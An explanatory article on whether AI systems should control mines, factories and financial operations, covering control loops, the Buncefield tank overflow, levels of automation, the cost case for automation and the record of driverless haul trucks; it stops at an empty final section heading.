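# Should AI systems control mines, factories and financial operations?

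## What would it mean to give an AI system control of an industrial operation?

Industrial automation means using machines instead of people to run processes such as pumping water, rolling steel or moving ore. It is much older than artificial intelligence (AI) and began with mechanical regulators, followed by electronic ones and then small industrial computers. Companies later added programs that learn from data, and since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 they have also adopted general-purpose language models. Some people now argue that AI should run mines, factories, transport and company finances, mainly because it would cost less than human labour. Others doubt that current models can do this safely. The two sides often mean different things by "AI" and "control".

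Operational technology is hardware and software that monitors or directly moves physical equipment, such as valves, motors and trucks. It differs from office computing in ways that matter for AI. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its 2023 guide that restarting an office computer is usually harmless, but restarting a plant controller may interrupt a process that has to run continuously. Operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead, and they keep the equipment for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers.

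### A loop around one tank

A control loop is designed to hold a quantity at a chosen value, called the set point. For example, a tank that supplies water to a factory might have a set point of three metres for its water level. Water enters at the top through a valve and leaves at the bottom at whatever rate the factory draws it. A sensor measures the level, and a controller, usually a small computer, compares the measurement with the set point and opens or closes the valve. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

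The simplest useful rule makes the correction proportional to the error:

valve opening = normal opening + K × (set point − measured level)

Suppose K is 50 percentage points per metre. If the level falls to 2.8 metres, the error is 0.2 metres and the valve opens by a further 10 percentage points. If the factory starts to draw more water permanently, the valve has to stay further open, but under this rule it does so only while some error remains, so the level settles a little below three metres. Engineers correct this well-known flaw by adding a second term that grows as the error accumulates, and often a third that responds to how fast the error is changing. Much of industry runs on rules of this sort, which involve no learning.

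Loops can also be nested, so that one sets the target for another. A slower program might decide every ten minutes how full the tank should be, based on the afternoon's production plan, and send that level to the fast loop as its set point. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. "Giving an AI control of the tank" could therefore mean that the AI moves the valve itself, picks the set point and leaves the valve to the old rule, or rewrites the rule. A language model that needs several seconds to answer could not keep a fast loop steady, but it could easily change a set point once an hour.

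Any form of control over an industrial operation, whether by people or an AI system, depends on sensors. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the UK regulators of major accident hazards, describes how a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A pipeline began filling Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005, while control-room staff monitored the level on a screen. At 03:05 the next morning, the reading stopped rising although the tank was still filling. The staff usually relied on alarms, but three of these used the same reading, so none of them sounded. An independent switch higher up the tank was meant to sound its own alarm and close the incoming valves if everything else failed. It failed too, because the installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position, apparently thinking the padlock was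 an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01.

That switch was a safety system, separate equipment that shuts a process down when a limit is crossed, whatever the main controller does. Larger plants have more elaborate safety systems, with their own sensors, logic and valves. NIST explains that they are kept separate so that a failure of the main controller does not also disable the protection. At Buncefield, three alarms failed to sound because they all relied on one gauge, which had stuck. The switch did not rely on that gauge, but it failed too, because of problems with its design and upkeep.

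In *The evolution of plant automation*, Summers argues that conventional controllers have become far more robust, but that this does not mean plants can rely on them for both control and safety and do without separate safety equipment. Some vendors nevertheless now sell products that combine the two functions in a single device.

### The layers of a plant

A plant contains hundreds or thousands of such loops, and engineers commonly sort the equipment around them into levels, in a scheme called the Purdue model. The tank's sensor and valve are field devices, at level 0, and its controller is at level 1. Operators work at level 2, where they supervise a whole line or process from their screens and change set points. Level 3 covers the site, including its production systems and the databases that store past sensor readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks, which handle orders,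 accounts and email.

The number of levels varies between versions of the scheme. O'Reilly's *Architecture and Communication in an Industrial Control System* traces it to Williams in 1994 and counts five levels. Nasby (2019) explains that the original ran only from 0 to 4 because its designers did not anticipate applications hosted outside the company.

The levels also serve a security purpose. NIST advises companies that follow the model to set their firewalls so that a level 4 device cannot communicate directly with anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. A compromised office laptop then has no direct route to the valve. Real plants are less strictly separated, and SANS, a security training organisation, reports critics' view that cloud services and the demand for live plant data have ended the closed hierarchy. Still, the model shows that giving a cloud-based AI control of a plant would require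 somebody to build a path from the outermost layer down to the equipment.

A company's ledger and payment software are already on the business network, so a program at level 4 with the right permissions can send funds to a stranger without access to the systems that control physical equipment.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind is conventional automation, in which engineers write the rules and equations by hand. The tank's controller is an example, and so are many safety systems. An engineer can trace each action back to a written rule and check in advance what the rule will do with a given reading. The result can still be unsafe, because the reading may be wrong or the rules may not cover the situation. Conventional automation is used mostly at levels 1 and 2.

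A learned controller is a program that engineers train, on data or in simulation, to operate one particular process. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the program tries actions, receives a score for the outcome, and shifts towards actions that score well. The resulting controller can outperform handwritten rules, but it can also stop working for reasons that nobody wrote down. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned controller that flew a racing drone around a course half a second faster than the Swiss champion. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed it because its training did not carry over.

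A system's operating domain is the engineering term for the conditions in which it was designed and tested to work. For the drone, that was roughly one track. Testing can show how often a learned controller errs within its domain, but past performance is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Mathematical guarantees would help, and researchers have used control theory to constrain learned controllers, but the National Academies find that the complexity of most robotics problems limits where such methods apply.

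The third kind, the language-model agent, is a general-purpose language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write text. A user describes the job in words, and the model works out which tools to call, without being trained for that particular kiln or ledger. This flexibility is appealing because one product could in principle read maintenance logs, order parts and adjust a set point. It also makes the agent's behaviour hard to predict. Because its input can be any text, its operating domain is hard to define, let alone test across. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Switching the randomness off makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

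*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, gives the clearest account of where companies use each kind of AI. It places machine learning typically at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In nearly all of its examples, AI detects, predicts or recommends rather than operating equipment. For instance, a model spots early signs of a failing machine and alerts an operator, or estimates when a part will need replacing. The example closest to direct control is at level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state.

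An operation can mix these kinds of control, and the difference depends on which system makes the decisions while the plant is running. If a language model drafts the program for the tank's controller and an engineer checks and installs it, the tank runs on conventional automation. If the agent rewrites that program whenever it decides to, the agent controls the tank.

### Four levels of authority

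How much a system is allowed to do is separate from how it works. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea machines, proposed a scale from complete human control to complete computer control. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation* gives a revised version with eight steps. In the middle, the computer picks an action and performs it if a human approves. At the next step, it performs the action unless a human disapproves.

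Four levels are enough for deciding what to hand over to an AI system. At the advice level, the AI suggests an action and a person carries it out. At the approval level, the AI acts after a person consents. Under bounded control it acts alone within fixed limits, and under full control it acts with no outside limits. The table applies these levels to two hypothetical decisions: raising a kiln's temperature from 1,450 °C to 1,460 °C, and paying a supplier's £4,000 invoice.

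| Level of authority | Raising the kiln's temperature | Paying the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI recommends 1,460 °C. An operator decides and enters the new set point. | The AI reports that the invoice matches an order. A clerk makes the payment. |
| Approval | The AI prepares the change, and the controller applies it once an operator consents. | The AI prepares the payment, and the bank sends it once a manager consents. |
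| Bounded control | The AI makes the change alone. The controller refuses anything outside 1,440–1,470 °C. | The AI pays alone. The bank refuses any payment over £5,000 or to an account not on an approved list. |
| Full control | The AI may set any temperature and change the permitted range. | The AI may pay any sum to any account and change the list. |

Bounded control is only as reliable as whatever enforces the limits. In the table, the kiln's controller and the bank enforce them, and the AI cannot alter either. Instructing a language model never to exceed 1,470 °C does not set an outside limit, because the instruction works only if the model follows it. Sheridan and Verplank's step in which the computer acts unless a human disapproves also belongs under bounded control, because silence counts as permission. It is easy to mistake for approval, but it offers much less protection if the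 person is away.

Full control, defined this way, is rarer than talk of "autonomous" plants suggests. If a kiln has an independent shutdown system, nobody has full control of it, including the human operators. A plant can also use different levels of automation for different stages of a job, a refinement that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens introduced in 2000. For example, it might fully automate collecting and analysing data but let a person choose what to do.

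### When is an operation critical?

An operation is critical when harm from an error can reach people outside the firm, spread quickly, or be hard to reverse. Any one of these is enough, so a machine that can kill a worker qualifies because death is irreversible. A kiln does not qualify if the worst an error can do is spoil a batch, since the firm loses money but can make another.

Buncefield meets the definition in three ways. A gauge stuck on one petrol tank, and the tank had been overflowing for less than half an hour when a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across caught fire. The explosion injured over 40 people and, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*, significantly damaged nearby homes and businesses. Fuel and firefighting chemicals also seeped into the chalk below, which holds drinking water. Water supplies were not contaminated, but the COMAH Competent Authority could not rule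 out long-term pollution.

Harm can also spread from one industry to another. NIST describes how losing a communications link in a power grid could force a large generator offline, unbalance the grid and black out a wide area, including the refineries and waterworks that rely on the grid for power.

Governments tend to define criticality by sector. The US lists sixteen critical sectors, including chemicals, energy, transport, water and financial services, but mining is not listed separately. Such lists are useful for regulators but too coarse for deciding what to automate, because almost every sector contains both critical and non-critical work. At a bank, for example, controlling thousands of customers' payments is critical but ordering stationery is not. A water company's tank may matter a great deal or very little, depending on what it holds and who lives downhill.

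### Why both sides can be right

People who say that AI already runs mines usually mean driverless haul trucks, which are purpose-built machines confined to the roads of a particular site. People who say that nobody can trust AI with a plant increasingly mean language models, and CISA and its partners have given them official support, writing that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Both claims can be true because they concern different systems. The same language-model agent might reconcile an invoice, misread an email and help run a chemical reactor, none of which a truck's driving software can do.

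The trucks' record is therefore weak evidence for putting an agent in charge of a refinery, and an agent's mistakes in an accounts department are little reason to doubt the trucks. Even two language-model agents may pose very different risks if one drafts set points for an operator to check and the other can change them overnight with nothing in place to block the change.

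## Would AI control be cheaper than human labour?

The usual case for giving AI control of an operation is that it would cost less than paying people. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. An AI system can do the work at least as well as the people who do it now.
2. The system costs less to buy and run than the firm gains in saved wages and extra output.
3. Any accidents it adds will, on average, cost less than the firm saves.
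4. If one way of running an operation is cheapest for the firm, the firm should adopt it.

Conclusion: firms should hand such operations to AI systems.

In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, accept that AI will at first assist workers because its abilities are limited (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). In the long run, they expect AIs that replace workers outright to be "far more competitive", so that any nation that declines to adopt AI falls far behind. For example, a person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of people, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

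That shows how robots could remove a bottleneck, but not that they would be cheaper. Barnett and his co-founders don't estimate the cost of the robot, its repairs or the things it breaks. They also have a commercial interest in the answer. Fortune reported that Mechanize's website described the company's potential market by adding up human wages worldwide.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that full automation is not inevitable and that people can choose which technologies to develop. His objection bears mostly on premise 4. Even if the prediction that competition will push firms towards AI control is correct, it gives nobody a reason to welcome that control.

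Economists also study full automation. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews work on how advanced AI could affect growth. Economists can assume in a growth model that machines replace workers, but a mine owner has to find out what replacing them costs.

### The sum for one mine

For a single operation, the yearly comparison is:

net gain = (wages saved + value of extra output) − (computing + maintenance + supervision + yearly capital cost) − added expected loss

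Yearly capital cost is the price of the equipment spread over the years it lasts, plus interest. Supervision is the cost of paying people to watch the system. Expected loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. Because people also cause accidents, only the loss beyond what they would cause counts. If the AI system has fewer accidents than people do, this term is negative and the gain increases.

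In the trade magazine *Skillings Mining Review*, Pitts gives an illustrative example of a copper mine that moves 90 million tonnes a year with 40 very large trucks. Making them driverless would cost $2.5 million per truck, including communications and other site equipment, or $100 million in all. He puts the saving at $0.50 a tonne, or $45 million a year, which would repay the investment in about 2.2 years.

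The $0.50 already accounts for supervision, since the mine still pays controllers, technicians and network engineers, but not for added accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that the driverless fleet adds a 2% chance each year of an accident costing $500 million. The expected loss would rise by $10 million a year, which would reduce the annual saving to $35 million and lengthen the payback period to 2.9 years. An added chance of 9% would eliminate the saving.

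| Added yearly chance of a $500 million accident | Added expected loss per year | Saving left per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $45 million | 2.2 years |
| 2% | $10 million | $35 million | 2.9 years |
| 5% | $25 million | $20 million | 5 years |
| 9% | $45 million | $0 | Never |

The payback calculation compares the saving with the full $100 million cost of the equipment, while the yearly formula subtracts part of that cost each year. If the equipment lasts ten years, it costs $10 million a year before interest, and the net gain falls to zero at an accident probability of 7%.

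The result depends heavily on how much an accident could cost. Pitts thinks a death or major collision could close a site for weeks and cost tens of millions of dollars. A 2% annual chance of a $50 million accident would reduce the saving by $1 million a year and hardly change the payback period. If the accident cost $5 billion, a 0.9% annual chance would wipe out the saving. A fleet of trucks in a pit seems unlikely to do damage on that scale, but a chemical plant next to a town might.

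A firm would also struggle to learn from its own experience whether the annual probability of the accident is 2% or 9%. A mine has an 82% chance of going ten years without it if the probability is 2%, and still has a 39% chance if it is 9%. A decade without the accident at one site is therefore weak evidence that the investment was good.

A slow start can also delay the payback. Pitts warns that productivity often falls in the first year and that most mines reach the full saving only after 18 to 24 months. If the saving rose evenly from zero over that time, the payback period would lengthen to 3.0–3.2 years, a bigger delay than the 2% accident risk causes. The trucks also need a network that works 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of failure a year.

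### How much of the cost is wages?

Replacing workers cannot save more than the workers cost. If labour makes up 30% of an operation's costs, a system that did all the workers' jobs for free would cut total costs by 30%.

In Pitts's breakdown, labour accounts for $0.90 (37%) of the $2.45 it costs to haul a tonne. The driverless fleet saves only $0.25 of that labour cost. It saves another $0.10 on fuel and consumables and $0.10 on maintenance and tyres, and gains $0.05 from higher productivity. Half of the $0.50 benefit therefore comes from sources other than employing fewer people, and that half alone would repay the investment in 4.4 years. A decade earlier, *Autonomous Haul System Savings* (Miller and Price, 2016) also noted that large iron-ore miners reported improvements far greater than a smaller workforce could explain.

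Pitts's labour figures need some caution. They are not official statistics, and he doesn't name a mine as their source. At $0.90 a tonne, labour would cost this mine $81 million a year. He says each truck needs four or five operators to run around the clock, so 40 trucks need 160 to 200 operators. That works out at more than $400,000 per operator, so either the $81 million covers many other workers too or it is too high. He also says the number of workers per truck typically falls by 60%, while labour costs in his breakdown fall by only 28%. For both to be true, each remaining worker would have to cost 80% more.

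Readers who treat official figures for labour's share as the limit on savings would also overestimate how much automation could lower a product's price. Statistical agencies usually report pay as a share of value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it spends on materials, fuel and other bought-in supplies. If a manufacturer has $200 million in sales, buys $120 million of materials and pays $40 million in wages, then wages are half of its value added but only a fifth of its revenue.

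The limit also varies within an industry. A bank's payments office spends most of its budget on salaries, so replacing the staff with an AI agent could in principle save a great deal. A refinery may need only a handful of control-room operators per shift, and their pay is small next to the cost of crude oil. An AI controller there would have to justify its cost mainly through better yields or lower fuel use.

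### When does automation pay?

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined which tasks would be cost-effective to automate with computer vision, software that interprets images. Early research on AI and jobs had mostly measured exposure, or how much of an occupation's work AI might affect. According to Brookings, 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23% of worker tasks, measured by pay, were both feasible and cost-effective. Brookings attributes the difference to last-mile costs, the expense of adapting a general system to a particular business. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg, in remarks reprinted by MIT News, that he expected more automation in retail and healthcare and less in construction and mining.

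Those estimates are from early 2024 and say little about today's language models. Several of the same researchers have since dropped the assumption that a firm either automates a task or leaves it alone. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how accurate a system to pay for. Their model has two sides:

- **The cost of accuracy.** The researchers adapted vision models using different amounts of data, training and model size, and measured how performance improved. Each further improvement costs more than the last, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good.
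- **The value of accuracy.** They measure how much uncertainty about the right answer remains after the AI has done its part, using a quantity called entropy. They assume that workers need time in proportion to the uncertainty they have to resolve, so a more accurate model saves more of their time.

A firm pays for accuracy up to the point where the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. In an invented example, an inspection task costs $1 million a year in wages. A fairly accurate system costs $200,000 and saves $700,000 in wages, for a net gain of $500,000. A nearly perfect one costs $900,000 and saves the full $1 million, for a net gain of $100,000. The firm does better by buying the cheaper system and keeping a few inspectors.

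Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 vision-related tasks in 263 US occupations, and surveyed 3,778 workers and experts about the accuracy each task required. They found that individual firms would gain from automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks, mostly through partial automation. The 11% and the earlier 23% come from different models, so the lower figure is not evidence that AI became less useful between the two studies.

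These results cast doubt on premise 2 for full AI control. Critical operations need nearly perfect accuracy, and costs rise fastest in that range. The cheapest arrangement may therefore be for AI to handle routine decisions and people to handle the rest.

Barnett and colleagues expect that kind of sharing to be temporary, while Li and colleagues think it will often last. Much depends on how many customers can share the cost of development. Li and colleagues find that when one supplier serves every firm with the same task, far more tasks become worth automating and the best level of automation rises. Thousands of companies process similar invoices, so a supplier could afford to make an invoice agent very accurate, whereas a single customer would have to pay for the last few points of accuracy in a controller for one unusual kiln.

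The model also fits control rooms poorly, because it assumes that a firm can cut a worker's hours gradually as the AI improves. If a plant must have an operator present all night in case something goes wrong, an AI that makes 90% of the decisions saves none of that operator's wages. The firm saves them all at once when it decides it can do without the operator, which also increases the risk.

### Do falling AI prices settle the question?

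Companies that sell access to language models generally charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Token prices matter a lot for agents but very little for driverless trucks, whose main costs are equipment and staff.

A job's cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it takes. If the price halves but a newer model writes four times as much text while reasoning, the job costs twice as much. This is one reason why estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper disagree so widely:

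| Source | What the researchers measured | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Price per token to match a fixed benchmark score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks at a fixed level | 13 times |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality, across models on sale | About 40% |

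Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the highest figures for how fast AI prices have fallen. It found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the price of reaching other performance milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. It cautioned that the steepest falls were recent and might not last.

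Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also accounted for the number of tokens by calculating the cost of running whole benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, the fall was almost half as large. The software result is the least certain because it rests on only 19 models.

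Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Operators of critical equipment have good reason to want the best model available, so their bills may rise even while costs fall sharply for firms that are satisfied with last year's quality.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Suppliers barely cut the prices of existing models. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable and sold at similar prices. The constant-quality price did not fall at all from January to July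 2026.

Zhu's figure is lower partly because he tracks the whole range of models on sale, while the other researchers track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. A buyer who switches supplier whenever something cheaper appears will save more than his index suggests. A plant is unlikely to switch that often, because it would have to test each new model on its own equipment.

The price of a completed task matters most to such a buyer, and the evidence on it conflicts. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the underlying estimate tracks the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting that reaches each level of performance. His own data could not confirm or refute it. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. His estimates ranged from a fall to a rise, and none was statistically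 distinguishable from no change. He has withdrawn an earlier per-task result for this reason.

The dispute over AI prices may not matter much for many control jobs. If an agent reviews a kiln's set point once an hour at $1 per review, the bill is $8,760 a year. That is far less than one operator's salary, and a further tenfold price cut would save less than $8,000. The larger costs are likely to be connecting the agent to the plant, checking its work and paying for its mistakes. Prices would matter a great deal if the agent reviewed the set point every minute, because the bill would then be $525,600 a year.

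Checking and redoing work can also use up most of an apparent saving. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length at which they succeed half the time. If a person has to redo every failed task, the average cost rises to 3% + 50% = 53% of the human cost, before anyone is paid to find the failures. Redwood also points out that the longer tasks models succeed on are probably the ones that happen to be cheap.

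Low prices don't help if the work is not good enough to use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Costs that fall on other people

Premise 4 assumes that the cheapest option for the firm is also worth doing. This can be false because the firm counts only the losses it has to pay for. At Buncefield, a petrol vapour explosion damaged the homes and businesses of people who had no say in how the depot measured the fuel in its tanks.

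In the mine example, a 9% yearly chance of a $500 million accident creates an expected loss that cancels the whole $45 million saving. If $300 million of the damage falls on people outside the company who are never compensated, the company's own expected loss is 9% of $200 million, or $18 million. It still expects to save $27 million a year and earn back its investment in 3.7 years, even though the total expected loss from accidents equals what the trucks save.

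Liability law can make the firm pay for harm to outsiders, but under limited liability its owners can generally lose only what they have invested in it. If the mine belongs to a separate company worth $150 million, an accident costs the owners at most $150 million, however much the courts award. At 9% a year, the expected loss is $13.5 million, and the payback falls to 3.2 years.

Above that limit, the owners' loss stops growing. A $5 billion disaster costs them the same $150 million as a $500 million one, so they gain no more financially from preventing the larger one. The distortion is therefore greatest in the most dangerous operations. It is smaller in a company with plenty of assets to lose, and lenders or insurers may insist on precautions because they would bear some of the loss.

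Lower labour costs account for $22.5 million of the firm's $45 million saving, but whether the economy gains from that part depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If they find equally productive jobs, the economy gains the work they do there. While they are unemployed, the firm's saving on their pay is matched by their loss of income.

Some of the differences favour automation. If driverless trucks keep people out of a dangerous pit, the workers and their families gain more than the firm saves in compensation and lost production. Cheaper copper also helps the people who buy it. A full account would include both these gains and the risk to neighbours, and for some operations the gains could be larger.

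Competition makes the problem harder to correct. A mine that pays for extra safeguards has higher costs than a rival that lets its neighbours bear the same risk, and in years without an accident the rival looks better run. AI control could therefore be "far more competitive", as Barnett and colleagues predict, even where its total cost, including everyone's losses, is higher than that of human labour.

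## What happened when mines and transport operators removed the drivers?

Mines have used driverless haul trucks since 2008, when Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, introduced the first commercial system. Nearly two decades of use have tested two premises of the cost argument, that a machine can do the work as well as people and that it does not add expensive accidents. Engineers wrote some of the trucks' software as explicit rules and trained other parts, such as obstacle recognition. Each truck works under bounded control, because it drives itself only along a path that a separate system has granted.

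### How a haul truck drives itself

A truck in an open pit repeats one job. It drives to an excavator, collects a load of ore or waste rock, carries the load to a dump or crusher, tips it out and goes back. Two publications explain the equipment: a University of Queensland white paper by Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, and a review that has not been through peer review, by Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues (2026), *Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems*. In outline, the system works like this:

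1. Mine staff keep a digital map of the roads, intersections, loading areas and dumps. Trucks can use a new road once somebody releases it in the control system.
2. The truck works out its position on the map from navigation satellites.
3. A central system gives the truck a destination and permission to drive along a stretch of road. Miners call this stretch the permission line, and people driving nearby can see it on a screen in their own vehicles.
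4. Laser scanners, radar and cameras on the truck detect obstacles.
5. The truck brakes if an obstacle or another vehicle enters its path. It also stops if it loses contact with the network.

People still drive water carts, graders, bulldozers and pickups on the same roads as the driverless trucks. Each vehicle broadcasts its position, and the control system draws a boundary around it where driverless trucks must stop. Removing all the drivers is still some way off. Ruiz del Solar, in *The Road to the Mine of the Future*, judges that robotics cannot yet run a mine with nobody on site.

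Stopping vehicles when they lose contact protects people, but it can be expensive. Cisco, which sells networks to mines, warns that if one vehicle's location data goes missing, every vehicle in the driverless zone may have to stop.

Some systems add a simulation. In *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe one they built and tested at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, China. A virtual copy of the mine receives the same commands as the real trucks and runs slightly ahead of them. If the virtual truck is about to hit a slope and roll over, the system stops the real one. The developers also use the virtual mine to test new software in snow, fog and dust, which would be dangerous with real trucks.

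### How many trucks are there?

In April 2026 Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). The truck carries 290 tonnes and works at a gold mine in Nevada. Komatsu says its customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with its driverless system, a figure Canadian Mining Journal also printed. Mines can also convert trucks they already own. Roy Hill, an Australian iron-ore mine, has moved over 500 million tonnes with 78 converted trucks, its operator and the supplier Epiroc reported in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

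China now has the largest fleet of driverless haul trucks. The research firm GlobalData counted 3,832 worldwide in July 2025 and 2,090 in China a month later, according to *WA leads way on autonomous vehicles*, from the Australian trade body HVIA. Numbers have grown faster than expected. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a count of 1,070 trucks in 2022 and a forecast of just over 1,800 by the end of 2025.

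The suppliers' own totals are harder to interpret. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) puts the fleet of CiDi, a Chinese supplier, at more than 1,700 vehicles across about 30 sites. In a press release, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026), its rival EACON claims over 2,500 trucks. The two totals add up to about 4,200, twice GlobalData's count for China eleven months earlier. The number of vehicles may have doubled in that time, or the companies may count vehicles that GlobalData leaves out. Huawei counted only 344 trucks in regular operation at open-pit coal mines at the end of 2024, according to Mining Technology.

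### What did the mines gain?

Most published figures on cost and output come from companies that run or sell the trucks. Huawei, for example, helped build the wireless network for 100 driverless electric trucks that started work at Yimin in May 2025. The company claims in *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet of 100 5G-A connected* (2025) that driverless operation there had reached 120% of human productivity by 2024.

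| Measure | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff per truck | From 4.5 to under 0.8 | Earlier studies that Chimbwanda and colleagues collected |
| Operating cost at Rio Tinto | 15% lower than with drivers | Earlier reporting that Chimbwanda and colleagues collected |
| Working time at Rio Tinto, 2017 | 700 more hours per truck | Earlier reporting that Chimbwanda and colleagues collected |
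| Most trips per truck per day at Yimin | From 26 to 35 | Chen and colleagues, who developed the system |
| Fuel per tonne at Yimin | Over 12% lower | Chen and colleagues, who developed the system |
| Productivity at Yimin | 120% of human drivers' | Huawei, a supplier |

Yimin once had 1,200 drivers for about 300 trucks, or four per truck. A fall from 4.5 people per truck to 0.8 is a cut of over 80%, compared with the 60% that Pitts gives as typical. Starting from 4.5 people per truck, a mine with 40 trucks would keep 32 people after the larger cut and 72 after the smaller one. The difference may arise because the 0.8 figure omits some of the technicians and network engineers a driverless fleet needs.

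Control-room staff make up only a small part of either figure. A controller quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues said that one person looks after 25 trucks on average. If that post also takes 4.5 people to fill around the clock, it adds only 0.18 people per truck. But mines struggle to recruit and keep controllers, and one researcher saw some work six hours or even a whole shift without a break.

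Rio Tinto's 15% saving is slightly smaller than the roughly 20% in Pitts's example. The 700 extra hours a year come to about two hours a day, which is also how long Yimin's human-driven trucks stood idle for shift changes. Some of the gain therefore comes from running trucks at times when they would otherwise have had no driver.

In the Yimin study, trucks with drivers lost two hours a day to shift changes and made 26 trips in the remaining 22 hours, or about 51 minutes per trip. The driverless trucks made 35 trips in 24 hours, or about 41 minutes per trip. Working through the shift changes would by itself have raised the number of trips from 26 to only 28. Faster loading and unloading saved just 53 seconds per trip.

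Most of the gain must therefore have come from faster driving and less waiting. The driverless trucks were allowed to travel at 40 km/h empty and 33 km/h loaded, while human drivers were limited to 30 km/h in both cases. Chen and colleagues present the higher limits as a benefit of better planning and control, which may be fair, but the comparison doesn't show what human drivers would have achieved at the same speeds. It also covers only five trucks, and some of the researchers are affiliated with a company, Waytous.

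Huawei's figure of 120% of human efficiency is even weaker evidence, because the company does not say what it measured or for how long. It says early tests reached 87% and later improvements raised this to 120%. If the figure means output per truck per day, working 24 hours instead of 22 would account for nearly half of the advantage over human drivers.

### Are driverless trucks safer?

The best-known safety result comes from BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Western Australia. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the mine's rate of haul-truck incidents, counting trucks with and without drivers, fell by more than 90% over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived. The figure comes from work led by Pascoe, whose doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), was the first study of such incidents at a mine. Rio Tinto has reported about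 a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at sites with drivers.

A fall of 90% is too large to dismiss, and there is a clear reason to expect some benefit, because no driver is in the cab to be hurt. When lightning struck a driverless truck in 2018, a tyre exploded and damaged the empty cab. But Jimblebar is one mine, and comparing its record before and after the change cannot separate the effect of the trucks from that of other improvements made in the same years. Collisions also continued. Australia's Mining Monthly's *BHP issued with improvement notice over Jimblebar crash* describes how two driverless trucks lost their grip on a haul road there and hit each other, one travelling at about 14 km/h and the other at 27 km/h.

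Major accidents are rarer than the incidents in these counts, so estimating their rate takes far more driving. Chen and colleagues say their system has covered 4.1 million kilometres at more than 30 mines without a major accident. If such accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre, the chance of having none in n kilometres is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A record of n kilometres without a major accident therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n.

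For 4.1 million kilometres, that limit is one major accident every 1.4 million kilometres. A fleet of 40 trucks, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would cover 2 million kilometres a year, so the record would still be consistent with more than one major accident a year. To show that the yearly chance of a disaster at such a mine is below 2%, the trucks would have to drive 300 million kilometres without one, which would take a single fleet 150 years. EACON claims 120 million kilometres for all its trucks, which would not be enough even if none had ever had a serious accident.

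### The turn that the driver did not expect

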